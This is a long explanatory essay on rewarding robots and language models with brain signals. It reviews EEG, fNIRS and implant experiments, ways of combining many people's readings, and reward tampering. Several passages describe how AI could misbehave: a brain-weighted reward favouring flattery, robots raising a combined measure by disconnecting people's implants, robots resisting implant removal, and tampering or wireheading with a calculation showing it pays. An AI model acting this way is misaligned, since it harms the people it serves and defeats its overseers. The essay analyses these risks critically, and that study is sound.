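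It is less clear what the arm learned about people. The volunteers had watched a different robot, so their brains couldn't have reacted to how close this arm came to the bottle. The reward could depend on the arm's behaviour only if a program played brain recordings of reactions to errors when the arm did something wrong, and the paper doesn't explain how recordings were matched to movements. If so, a programmer had defined what counted as an error, and the brain data added realistic noise to that definition. The experiment would then be a useful test of whether an arm can learn from a signal as unreliable as EEG, but not of whether it can learn what people want. The paper attributes the arm's less efficient paths to the aim of following users' implicit preferences, such as keeping clear of obstacles, but the volunteers never saw this arm, so it had no reactions to its paths to learn from.

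A master's thesis by Kim (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the same experiment with the same figures, so it isn't an independent replication.

In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the same recordings to train a simulated seven-jointed arm for 250,000 steps. They changed the brain reward to 0.5 − p, where p is the decoder's estimated probability of an error, so a probability of 50 per cent adds nothing. At 90 per cent, the brain reward is −0.4, and with a weight α of 0.3, this reduces the arm's reward by 0.12.

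This arm succeeded 22 per cent of the time without the brain signal, 37 per cent with α at 0.3, and only 14 per cent with α at 0.5. The arm with the strongest brain signal also had the fewest collisions on average. The researchers think it became overcautious and suggest that this could be useful where safety matters more than speed. Their explanation is plausible, since an arm that hardly moves has few collisions, but the number of collisions varied so widely that the difference could be due to chance.

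The first experiment showed the opposite pattern, with the best results at the highest weight tested, 0.7. The two experiments calculated the brain reward differently, so the weights aren't directly comparable. Still, engineers may have to find a good weight by trial and error for each task. In both experiments, the researchers could identify the best weight because they had a hand-written definition of success. Engineers couldn't tune the weight this way for a robot that relied only on Anna's brain signals, because they would have no such definition.

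### Blood flow from the same scene

Sinapov's group at Tufts uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), the method behind the optical headsets. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), the group trained decoders that use blood flow at the front of the brain to estimate how well a machine was performing. It then used the decoders to train a robot.

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 21 people aged 19 to 27. Some had watched a robot fetch and place an object, some had steered it with a controller, and some had done both. The researchers replayed the recordings to a simulated robot that was learning to pick up a cube. Each reading came with the action the person was watching or performing at that moment, so the robot learned from reactions to the movements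 in its own training data. This is an improvement on replaying reactions to a different robot, although here too nobody was recorded while the robot was learning.

They tried putting the signal into three parts of the learning algorithm: the reward, the learned value of each action (which the algorithm uses to decide what to do), and the priority of each memory (which determines how often the algorithm goes back over it). Changing the learned values helped most, changing the priorities helped a little, and changing the reward made little or no difference.

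This raises a doubt about the proposal, which puts the brain reading in the reward. The researchers think that learned values worked best because they influence the robot's behaviour most directly. The finding may also be specific to their algorithm, which learns partly from failed attempts by treating the place where the cube ended up as the goal. It then recalculates the reward for that new goal, which could weaken any signal added to the original reward. The finding comes from one simulated task, so it doesn't settle where a brain signal should be used.

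To check that the gains came from the brain signal, Santaniello's group flipped the decoder's outputs at random. The more outputs they flipped, the closer the robot's performance came to that of a robot without the signal. So the decoder was supplying useful information, but much of it came from the labels the group had used to train the decoder, which compared each action with what a nearly perfect control program would have done. The group acknowledges that these labels may not match the watcher's own opinion. Anyone who has such a program could use it to train the robot directly, without recording brain signals.

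The brain signal also stopped helping once the robot was succeeding more than about 20 per cent of the time. In the household example, the robot can already boil a kettle and needs to learn how Anna likes her tea. This experiment provides no evidence that the signal would help with that.

Decoders that sorted actions into two classes scored 0.67 to 0.72 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect decoder. Adding a middle class lowered the score to between 0.47 and 0.50, and the robot generally learned less well. The researchers used four-second windows to avoid accounting for the delay in blood flow, and they list a proper treatment of it as future work.

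### A rat, a lever and a robot arm

The closest test of an implanted reward sensor used one rat. In *A Symbiotic Brain-Machine Interface through Value-Based Decision Making*, Mahmoudi and Sanchez (2011) wanted to build prosthetic arms that could keep learning from paralysed people, who can't demonstrate the correct movements. They divided the learning program into an actor and a critic. The actor used signals from the rat's motor cortex to select the arm's movements, and the critic used signals from the nucleus accumbens to evaluate each movement.

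The researchers first recorded from the accumbens of three rats that pressed levers for water. Of 66 neurons, 63 per cent changed their firing as the rats approached a lever, but some fired more and others less. The critic therefore had to learn to combine the activity of many neurons into one number.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained a rat to watch a robot arm through the clear wall of its cage. When the arm reached the lever marked by a light, the rat got water. On some training trials the arm went to the wrong lever, and the rat got an unpleasant tone and no water. They then implanted 32 electrodes and isolated signals from 20 neurons in the motor cortex and 23 in the nucleus accumbens.

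The researchers trained the critic to give +1 when the arm moved towards the target and −1 when it moved away. The critic was right 72 per cent of the time on trials it hadn't trained on. The actor started with random settings and chose among 12 directions. After 16 of 40 trials, the arm was reaching the target every time. When the researchers replaced the critic's output with random values of +1 and −1, the arm reached the target only once.

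Once the critic was trained, the actor received no task reward, and every correction came from the rat's accumbens. The result also agrees with the noise calculation, since a critic that is wrong 28 per cent of the time shrinks the average rewards to 44 per cent but keeps their order if its mistakes are spread evenly. This is stronger evidence than any of the scalp experiments that a noisy implanted signal can train a robot.

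However, the task had only one target, so the actor could succeed by always choosing the same direction, whatever the rat's motor cortex was doing, and the value it assigned to moving forward, right and up did rise above the others. Unlike the actor, the critic needed labels, so the researchers had to know where the target was before they could teach it which movements were good.

The critic may also have learned to recognise the sight of the arm approaching a lever rather than the rat's expectation of water. Letting the rat drink its fill before the session would help distinguish the two. The critic's response should then weaken if it tracks the value of water, but stay the same if it tracks the arm's position.

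Mahmoudi and Sanchez also note that the accumbens gets used to familiar goals and may give less feedback over time, so in their simulations they gradually turned learning off once the actor had mastered a task. That is reasonable for a prosthetic arm whose task stays the same, but a robot that stopped learning once it could make Anna's tea wouldn't adapt if she switched to coffee.

### Critics that know when they are unsure

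*A confidence metric for using neurobiological feedback in actor-critic reinforcement learning* (Prins, Sanchez and Prasad, 2014) addresses the critic's mistakes. It reports that in earlier work the actor could be no more accurate than its critic, and that critics decoding reward from animals' brains had been right less than 90 per cent of the time.

This is compatible with the calculation in which rankings survive noise, because that calculation lets the robot average over as many trials as it needs. The actors in these experiments had about a hundred trials and changed their settings after every one, so a single wrong reading could undo what an actor had learned from several right ones. A robot with years of afternoons to learn could take smaller steps, but Anna would have to put up with its slow progress.

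To address this, Prins and her co-workers had the critic output a measure of its confidence, so that the actor could ignore doubtful readings. They tested this with recordings from a marmoset that moved a robot arm to one of two targets for food. The actor's accuracy rose from 77 to 83 per cent with a critic that was right 90 per cent of the time, and from 50 to 63 per cent with one that was right half the time.

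The second improvement was possible because the researchers simulated the critic, taking only the actor's input from the marmoset's brain. Their program identified for the actor exactly which of the critic's readings were wrong. Without that information, a critic that is right half the time in a two-way choice is no more informative than a coin toss. Because the program identified every error, the results are an upper limit on what a confidence measure could achieve. A real decoder could base its confidence on how far a reading lies from the boundary between good and bad, but the researchers acknowledge that the actor would still learn from readings that were both confident and wrong.

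The technical review *Neural Decoders Using Reinforcement Learning in Brain Machine Interfaces* notes that several other studies with the same kind of actor did not take the critic's rewards from the accumbens either. The 2011 experiment involved only one animal, and it therefore has little direct support from later work.

### From robot arms to language models

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using brain signals to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. He calls the method *reinforcement learning from human brain*. People would read and rate a model's answers, as they do in RLHF, while wearing an EEG headset or lying in an fMRI scanner. The recordings would supply a second source of reward alongside the ratings. Training would then aim to maximise the average of

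r(x, y) + α × B(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y is the model's answer. The first term, r, is the reward predicted from people's ratings, and B is a number derived from brain activity in areas that respond to value. The last term, which is standard in RLHF, compares the model's current probability of giving the answer, π(y|x), with a reference model's probability, π₀(y|x), and β sets how heavily to penalise the model for drifting from the reference.

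The weight α could determine whether training favours honesty or flattery. Suppose an honest answer to Anna's question scores 0.7 from ratings and 0.2 from brain activity, a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.5, and the last term is the same for both. Ratings alone favour the honest answer. With α at 0.5, the honest answer gets 0.8 and the flattering one 0.85, so training favours flattery. These numbers are invented, but a rater may enjoy an answer that she knows she shouldn't reward.

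People wearing headsets would never see most of the answers a model produces in training, so Donoso suggests training another model to predict the brain signal for those answers. His proposal is therefore a version of the design in which researchers record volunteers for a while and then train on predictions. A slow method such as fMRI could be good enough, because the rater would be judging a whole answer instead of a single word.

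Donoso's paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method. He cites experiments in which EEG signals guided robots, and a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that used EEG to align a language model's outputs with people's preferences in image generation. These studies support the general idea that brain signals can contribute to training, but not his specific claim that recordings from the brain's valuation areas would make foundation models follow human values better. He acknowledges that nobody knows how much brain data this would take, or how to keep a model from learning only the peculiarities of a few people's brains. Donoso works for Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

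Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, is more optimistic. He coined the term *passive brain–computer interface* for a device that reads a person's mental state without surgery or any effort on their part. According to Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals*, he thinks continuous neural feedback could train AI far better than ratings do, and that passive interfaces may be the most concrete way to solve the alignment problem. He also warns that social networks could use people's unconscious reactions to manipulate them. Zander co-founded Zander Labs, which develops passive interfaces, so he would benefit if AI companies agreed with him.

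A headset could collect thousands of reactions while a rater reads, but none of the robot experiments compared brain signals with ratings from the same people. Santaniello's group lists comparison with other kinds of human feedback as future work. Donoso argues that cost should be measured as the extra expense of adding a headset to a rating session that would take place anyway. A developer could spend the same money on more ratings, so a useful trial would train one model with the headset data and another with the extra ratings, then ask people not involved in the training which model they preferred.

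## Combining many people's signals and sending the result to robots

In the experiments with machines, nobody had to settle disagreements between the people who supplied the brain signals. The builders of the proposed system will have to, because the same action can please Anna and wake the nurse. They must choose a rule that combines everyone's readings into one number that the robots can learn from.

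### Four measures and one evening

Call person i's reading xᵢ and the number of people n. The main candidates are:

sum = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

mean = sum / n

minimum = the lowest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

normalised sum = (x₁ − m₁)/s₁ + … + (xₙ − mₙ)/sₙ

In the normalised sum, mᵢ is the person's usual reading and sᵢ measures how much that person's readings vary.

Suppose three of the housemates are at home and the robot has time for one job. In option X, it accompanies Anna while she practises the trumpet, which raises her reading by 3 and lowers the other two by 1 each. In option Y, it cooks dinner for the other two, which raises their readings by 1 each and leaves Anna's unchanged. If everyone starts at 0, the readings sum to 1 for X and 2 for Y, so a robot that maximises the sum chooses Y.

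Suppose a technician fits Anna's implant with an amplifier that doubles her readings. The sum for X becomes 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, while Y still gives 2, so the robot plays the piano instead, even though nobody feels any different about either option. Using the minimum avoids this error, because it is −1 for X and 0 for Y with either amplifier. But if the technician moves Anna's zero point so that all her readings are 2 lower, the robot's choice changes under the minimum, though not under the sum.

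| Anna's readings | Sum for X | Sum for Y | Minimum for X | Minimum for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Doubled | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Lowered by 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

If the same people count under both options, ranking the options by the sum of people's signals requires a common unit but not a common zero, and ranking by the mean gives the same order. Ranking by the minimum requires identifying who is worst off, which takes a common zero and usually a common unit too.

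In a large population, the minimum also depends heavily on measurement errors. If a million people felt exactly the same and their decoders made independent errors that followed a bell curve, the lowest reading would be nearly five standard deviations too low. The robots would all try to help whoever had the largest downward error or a broken implant, and they would get no reward for Anna's tea.

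### Comparing Anna with the nurse

The builders of the implants can't put two people's readings on a common scale the way engineers do with two thermometers, by dipping both in ice water and then in boiling water, because they have no event that they know to be equally good for everybody. In the tea example, each decoder records 1 for the best moment of its user's calibration session, which may have been a prize for Anna and a sip of juice for the nurse, who had just worked all night.

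Many modern economists reject comparisons of happiness between people. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. An experimenter could scale each person's signal by counting these increases, or steps. If Anna can distinguish 20 steps between an ordinary moment and her best one, and the nurse can distinguish 10, then Anna's best moment counts for twice as much. But the experimenter would have to assume that every step is worth the same, and a person who notices finer differences between wines doesn't necessarily enjoy wine more.

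The brain adjusts to the range of rewards it has recently received, which makes it even harder to put people's signals on a common scale. In the animal experiments that Herd described, the same food produced a smaller dopamine response in an animal that had lately received more. Suppose each person's reading equals the value of a treat divided by the value of the largest one she recently received. Anna's largest was worth 10 and the nurse's was worth 4, so a cake worth 4 gives a reading of 0.4 for Anna and 1 for the nurse, and the robot gives it to the nurse. If those largest values are swapped next month, the same cake goes to Anna. No fixed conversion between the two women's readings can correct for this. The builders could try to undo the adjustment using a record of what each woman had received, but they would first have to value those treats in a common unit.

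The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains so much more from everything than other people do that maximising total utility would mean sacrificing everyone else to it. With implants, the monster could be an ordinary man whose electrode sits close to very active cells. If an hour of the robot's time raises his reading by 5 and anyone else's by 0.5, a robot that maximises the sum of the readings will spend every hour with him. The builders could cap all readings at 1, but then a good dinner and the birth of a child might both register as 1.

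### What Harsanyi proved

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding people's well-being together. He concedes at the start of *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that the naive idea of a sum of measurable, comparable utilities hadn't withstood criticism. His theorem instead derives a sum from assumptions about risk.

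Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets the theorem out. Take a fixed group of people and a set of gambles over what might happen to them. Rank the gambles by how good they are for each person, and then rank them by how good they are overall. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking obeys expected utility theory. That is, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that better gambles have a higher average utility.
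2. The overall ranking obeys the theory too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking matches a sum:

overall good = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, on a suitably chosen scale. The builders need to know which scale to use for each person, but the theorem doesn't specify it. Doubling all of Anna's utilities doesn't change how they rank her own gambles, but it can change which option has the highest sum. Harsanyi's conditions therefore allow either cooking dinner or playing the piano.

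The readings may not be utilities. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their reading. One plan produces readings of 0.81 for Anna and 0.01 for the nurse, and another produces 0.36 for each. The readings add up to 0.82 and 0.72, which favours the unequal plan. The utilities add up to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which favours the equal one. An engineer who accepted Harsanyi's theorem could still have good reason not to add raw readings.

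*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to the objective of a powerful AI. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew and understood more.) The essay advises designers against adding a term for equality because it considers the axioms more trustworthy than our intuitions about distribution. This advice is reasonable for utilities, which already account for a second biscuit mattering less than the first. It doesn't carry over to a decoder's output, which may need a correction like the square root before it is summed.

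The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi hadn't connected his utilities with well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" probably didn't refer to one precise quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to use utilities to make it precise. She considers the dispute largely verbal. Her reply defends Harsanyi persuasively but doesn't help the builders much. Even if they define well-being as utility, they have to test whether the readings measure it. They could offer Anna a choice between a guaranteed treat that gives a reading of 0.4 and a coin toss between treats that give readings of 0.8 and 0. If she isn't indifferent, the readings don't measure her utility.

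Critics also question the conditions themselves. Greaves cites the economist Peter Diamond among those who doubt that the overall ranking must obey expected utility theory. Suppose there is one slice of cake, and Anna and the nurse would gain equally from it. Giving it to Anna has the same expected sum as tossing a coin for it, but most people would consider the coin toss fairer.

In another argument, Harsanyi considered what a rational person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society. He thought she would maximise her expected utility, which for a fixed population means maximising the mean utility. John Rawls thought a person in a similar situation would judge each choice by the worst position she might end up in, which means maximising the minimum. Either way, she would need to compare how well off she would be as Anna with how well off she would be as the nurse.

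### Putting everyone on the same scale

Normalisation appears to solve the problem of units. In one version, each person's worst available option counts as 0 and their best as 1. Option X then gives Anna 1 and the two others 0, while option Y gives Anna 0 and the others 1 each. Y wins by 2 to 1, and doubling Anna's readings doesn't change the result.

With two options, however, this is a majority vote, because everyone's preference counts as 1 no matter how strong it is. If the robot could either treat Anna's migraine or put on a film that the other two slightly preferred, it would put on the film.

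Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose the robot could set off the smoke alarm all evening. This wouldn't change Anna's reading, because she is going out, but it would lower each of the others' readings by 9. For each of the others, the worst option is now −9 and the best is still +1, so X counts as 0.8. The totals are 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 for X and 2 for Y, so adding the alarm option makes the robot switch from dinner to the trumpet.

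The builders could instead divide each reading by the standard deviation of the person's past readings, so that the list of options no longer matters. But then people with uneventful lives get extra weight. If the nurse's readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a retired housemate's have one of 0.1, the same improvement of 0.2 counts as 0.4 for the nurse and 2 for the housemate. A robot could also make the housemate's next treat count for more by keeping his days monotonous.

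Subtracting each person's usual reading distorts comparisons more if the builders keep updating that reading. A woman in constant pain soon has a very low usual reading, so an ordinary painful day scores 0, the same as an ordinary day for someone in good health. Normalisation makes the numbers comparable only by assuming that differences between people's ranges are measurement errors, but some of those differences are real.

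### What a robot can do to the total

A robot can also raise its reward by changing who contributes to the measure. Suppose the four housemates' readings are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which sum to 2.2 and average 0.55. The last person is having a mildly good day. If the robot disconnects that person's implant, the mean rises to 0.67 and the minimum to 0.6, but nobody is better off.

The sum falls to 2, so it doesn't reward this. But it does reward removing anyone whose reading is below zero, as well as crowding. If the robot brings in ten lodgers who each read 0.1, and the crowding lowers everyone else's reading by 0.2, the sum is 1.4 + 1 = 2.4, but the mean is only 0.17. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which result is better, because it assumes a fixed population.

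| Measure | What has to be comparable | A way to raise it without helping anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Units, and the zero point if the population changes | Disconnect people with readings below zero |
| Mean | Units, and the zero point if the population changes | Disconnect people below the average |
| Minimum | Units and zero points | Disconnect whoever is worst off |
| Normalised sum | Nothing, by assumption | Make people's readings vary less before a treat |

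People could exploit the same weakness. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers how someone might bias an AI that follows society's combined values, for example by changing who makes up society through fertility policy or genocide.

The obvious protection is a fixed register of people, so that switching off an implant doesn't remove anyone from the count. Someone then has to decide how to count a missing reading. If it counts as 0, the robot gains by disconnecting anyone whose reading is below 0. If the computer carries the last reading forward, the robot gains by disconnecting people just after a high reading. If a missing reading counts as the worst possible value, even a flat battery sharply lowers the robot's reward, and the robot has a strong reason to stop people from having their implants removed.

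Even with a fixed register, adding up the readings can leave a minority unprotected. Suppose the robot reads the nurse's diary aloud, and the other three readings go up by 0.5 each while hers goes down by 1. The sum rises by 0.5. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that reinforcement learning resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. He expects that it will be harder to make such a system respect rights, which are claims that can't simply be added up. Using the lowest reading instead of the sum would protect the nurse here, but it would also keep the robot from doing anything that even mildly annoyed the person who was worst off.

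Engineers can add constraints, such as a rule against reading out private papers. Gabriel notes that engineers would have to specify these constraints fully in advance, and that learning systems tend to respect them only approximately. With such constraints, the proposal would go back to hand-written rules for the cases where mistakes are most serious.

### Whose readings count

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers who want an AI to follow society's values must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because its answers would depend on how they had set it up. He compares this with the history of voting, in which women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

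One difficult question is whether to include children. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections exclude them because they supposedly can't judge the candidates. An implant wouldn't require any judgement, so even a toddler could contribute a reading, and the toddler's robot would learn to bring things the toddler enjoys, such as sweets. Baum thinks excluding children may not matter much if their parents are included, since parents invest heavily in their children's success.

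Animal reward signals are in one way easier to work with than human ones, since researchers have already recorded reward-related activity from many rats and monkeys. But Baum writes that designers could scan a cow's brain without knowing what it is like to be a cow, so they would need sweeping assumptions to interpret the scan. He also writes that robots on livestock farms could continue or worsen the animals' mistreatment if they learned only from humans. Robots that learned from the animals as well might treat them better or, in an extreme case, conclude that they should set them free. If the readings were added together, the result could depend on whether one unit of a chicken's signal counted for a tenth or a thousandth as much as a farmer's, and nobody knows how to choose that weight.

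Future people have no brains to record. Baum suggests that living people act as proxies for those who can't take part. A proxy can vote on someone else's behalf, but the proxy's implant registers only the proxy's own reactions. Even if a robot could predict future people's readings perfectly, a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day would give a reward 30 years from now a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁸, so the robot would ignore the readings of people born after that.

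The most immediate problem is that people without implants would be left out of the combined signal. Baum discusses a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants, who get a faster journey while everyone else gets the pollution. He cites a study that found a car's programming can change its energy efficiency per mile by 13 per cent. People with implants would be like the occupants, because the robots would learn from their signals. Anna's robot could put her noisy dehumidifier against the neighbour's wall, and if he had no implant, his lost sleep wouldn't lower its reward. A model could predict his reading from other people's, but it would be least accurate for people unlike those who had volunteered for implants.

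Baum illustrates the problem of measuring values with an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers about how she ought to drive will save energy. An implant would probably pick up either the thrill of driving fast or her guilt about it, depending on where the electrode was. The designers therefore determine how the car drives when they choose how to measure her values.

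Implants have some advantages over votes for combining people's values. Suppose three people rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so voting gives no winner. Information about how strongly each person feels can break the cycle, and implant readings would provide it if they were comparable between people. Implants also send readings at a steady rate from everyone who wears them, so people who interact more don't supply more of the data. Baum recalls Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from whoever interacted with it most and was soon repeating obscenities.

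But some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. Baum points out that if an AI treated two such values as infinitely strong and they conflicted, it would have no way to choose between them. Neurons can't fire infinitely fast, so an implant would always give a finite number. This avoids the deadlock, but only by assigning a finite value to something the person believes is beyond any trade.

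RLHF involves these choices too. Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods tend to rely on combining people's values, often implicitly or indirectly. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum whose papers are cited above.) The implant proposal at least makes the formula explicit, so people can argue about it.

### A scanner that keeps people honest

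One experiment has used brain readings to make a group decision. Suppose the four housemates are considering soundproofing the walls and will split the cost according to how much each says it is worth to them. Each has a reason to understate its value and let the others pay, which economists call the free-rider problem. Economists want rules under which the group always makes the best choice, honesty is everyone's best strategy, the payments cover the cost and nobody expects to lose by taking part. A theorem shows that no rules can achieve all four if they rely only on what people report.

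Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, got around the theorem by adding a brain scan. Ten people played 50 rounds each. In each round, a computer assigned the player to a group of 5 to 25 and showed how much an abstract good was worth to that player, which was either low ($0 to $2) or high ($8 to $10). The good cost $5 per member. An fMRI scanner recorded the player's brain response to this value, and a program later used the recording to predict whether the value was high or low. The player then reported a high or low value. The group got the good if the reported values added up to more than its cost, and players paid a higher tax if their report didn't match the program's prediction.

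The program was right only 56 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 4 points. A simplified version of the rules explains how such a poor decoder can keep people honest. Suppose that lying saves a player S, that a mismatch costs a fine F, and that the decoder is right with probability a. An honest player pays the fine with probability 1 − a and a liar pays it with probability a, so honesty is the better strategy when

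(2a − 1) × F > S

At 56 per cent accuracy, a fine of a little over eight times S is enough. But honest players also pay it 44 per cent of the time, so they won't want to take part unless the rules give them money back in some other way.

Under the actual rules, players with a low value always did better by telling the truth, and players with a high value did better by telling the truth if accuracy was above 55 per cent. Players with low values told the truth 96.5 per cent of the time, and players with high values did so 99.5 per cent of the time. The groups achieved 93 per cent of the gains that a planner who knew everyone's value could have. In theory, the best rules without brain data would have achieved 23 per cent.

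That comparison is with a calculation, not a control group, so some of the honesty may have had other causes. Beliefs about the program's accuracy also mattered more than its actual accuracy, because the players got no feedback during the game. The researchers had told them that the program was right 60 per cent of the time in an earlier test, and the players guessed 64 per cent. Both figures are well above the threshold for honesty, but the program's actual accuracy was barely above it and below the 60 per cent that guarantees every player an expected gain.

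The result is encouraging for using brain readings in group decisions, but the proposal would use them differently. Krajbich and colleagues decided whether the group got the good based on what people said, and used the scans only to discourage lying. If they had used the readings alone, the group would have chosen correctly only about 54 per cent of the time, by a rough calculation that treats the program's errors as independent. Larger groups wouldn't help, because adding people increases the uncertainty about their true total as fast as it averages out the errors.

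Players also had a reason to cooperate with the scan, because a more accurate signal makes people less likely to pay a tax they don't deserve, as Krajbich told Reason in *A Solution to the Free Rider Problem*. Under the implant proposal, Anna would gain from a reading that exaggerated how much she liked things. She could learn to think of something delightful whenever the robot did what she wanted, and no report from her would contradict the reading.

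Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, suggested a use closer to the proposal. According to Caltech, he imagined scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway, instead of holding a vote on whether to pay for it. A pollster would need about 100 honest answers to estimate the share of people who value the road highly with a standard error of 5 percentage points. With a decoder that is right 56 per cent of the time, the state would have to scan about 7,000 people for the same precision. Decoding would also be harder, because in the experiment the researchers chose each value and displayed it as a number on a screen, while people's feelings about a highway have no preset number.

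### Learning from a million people at once

Suppose that the builders settle on the sum and a million people have implants. Anna's robot tries a new kind of tea, which raises her reading by half a standard deviation of its normal variation, σ. After N trials, the average has a standard error of σ/√N. If the robot already knows what her average would be without the tea, and counts an effect as real when it reaches two standard errors, then it needs

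0.5σ = 2σ/√N, so N = 16

The broadcast contains everyone else's variation too. When signals are independent, their variances add, so the sum of a million signals has a standard deviation of 1,000σ. The robot now needs

0.5σ = 2 × 1,000σ/√N, so N = 16,000,000

At one pot a day, Anna's robot would need 16 days with her own signal and about 44,000 years with the broadcast. Sending the mean instead wouldn't help, because dividing by a million shrinks the effect and the noise equally.

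Real readings aren't independent either, because a cold morning or a football result affects many people at once. If each pair of signals has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the sum rises to about 100,000σ, and the robot needs 160 billion trials. The robot could subtract the effects of weather and football if it had estimates of them, but the effects of every other robot's experiments would remain.

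A broadcast is much better for testing something that all the robots do together. If a million robots made the new tea at the same moment and everyone liked it as much as Anna did, the sum would rise by 500,000σ, which would stand out after one trial even with the correlated noise. But if half the people liked the tea and half disliked it equally, the sum wouldn't change. So the robots could learn what people like on average, but would have great difficulty learning what Anna likes.

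### Giving each robot its own reward

Computer scientists faced this difficulty long before anyone proposed broadcasting brain signals. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) surveys ways to design large systems of learning agents that have little central control but should together maximise a given *world utility*. In the implant scheme, the world utility is the combined measure.

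The simplest design gives every agent the world utility as its reward, as the broadcast does. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls this a team game. Its advantage is that the reward is *factored*, meaning an agent can't raise its own reward with a move that lowers the world utility. But the reward lacks *learnability*. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a reward is more learnable the more it depends on the agent's own move and the less on everyone else's.

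If Anna's robot received only Anna's signal, its reward would be highly learnable but no longer factored. It would need 16 trials to learn that she likes loud music in the afternoon, and it would never receive the nurse's reaction. A *difference reward* keeps both properties:

difference reward = combined measure − combined measure if the robot had done nothing

Suppose the readings of a million people would add up to 300,000 without music. The robot plays music, which raises Anna's reading by 0.6 and lowers the nurse's by 0.5, so the total is 300,000.1. The difference reward is 0.1, because the readings of everyone the robot didn't affect cancel out. The subtracted total doesn't depend on what the robot chose, so any choice that raises the difference also raises the total. Researchers in Wolpert and Tumer's field call one version the *wonderful life utility*, after the film in which a man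 sees what his town would have been like without him. Another version, the *aristocrat utility*, compares the agent's action with its average action instead of with doing nothing. It is easier to learn from but harder to compute.

A programmer can rerun a simulated afternoon with the robot switched off, but nobody can rerun a real one in Anna's house. The subtracted term therefore has to come from a model of how everyone would have felt without the robot, so the robot learns from the model's errors as well as from the implants. The builders could simplify the model by assuming that a robot affects only the people near it. This would be roughly right for a robot serving tea, but badly wrong for one that sends messages to strangers or orders goods from a polluting factory.

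Both remedies also cost Anna some privacy. An individual channel reports her reactions to her robot from moment to moment, and to anyone who can read the robot's memory. A difference reward is less direct, but if Anna was the only person in the room, then everyone else's readings cancel and what remains is the change in hers. The builders could send totals for small groups instead. The number of trials is then 16 times the size of the group:

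| People in the total | Trials needed | Time at one pot a day |
|---|---|---|
| Anna alone | 16 | About 2 weeks |
| The household of 4 | 64 | About 2 months |
| A street of 100 | 1,600 | Over 4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 16,000,000 | About 44,000 years |

A group of four gives Anna little protection, since two of the others may be at work and the third asleep. The builders could also add random noise to her signal before it leaves the implant. Noise with three times the standard deviation of her own readings would make a single reading almost useless to an eavesdropper, but the robot would need 160 trials instead of 16. An eavesdropper who intercepts the same signal and knows when Anna drank the tea can also average the readings, and so can learn that she likes it by the time the robot does.

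## Robots that change the signal instead of the world

However the builders combine the readings, a robot can raise its reward either by serving people better or by interfering with the equipment or the people. Alignment researchers call this interference *tampering*. They call it *wireheading* when forgery or direct stimulation produces the reward without the events that normally cause it. The word comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains.

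Tampering can earn a robot a higher return than honest service. Suppose that honest service earns Anna's robot an average of 0.2 per step, and that tampering would fix the reading at 1 permanently. A constant reward r has a return of r/(1 − γ), so with γ at 0.9, honest service is worth 2 and tampering is worth 10. Even if the robot earned nothing while preparing to tamper, it could prepare for 15 steps and still get a higher return than from honest service. With γ at 0.99, it could prepare for 160. If the builders raise γ so that the robot plans far enough ahead to treat Anna's shoulder, they also make longer tampering plans worthwhile.

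### The receiver, the sensor and the brain

A robot could tamper with the signal most easily at its own receiver, by overwriting each number before its learning algorithm reads it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a small grid world with one special tile. An agent that steps on the tile can alter its sensors so that every reward becomes about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the programming language handles safely and far more than the agent could earn without tampering. The programmers added the tile to illustrate the problem, so the demonstration doesn't show how often real systems would find such an opportunity.

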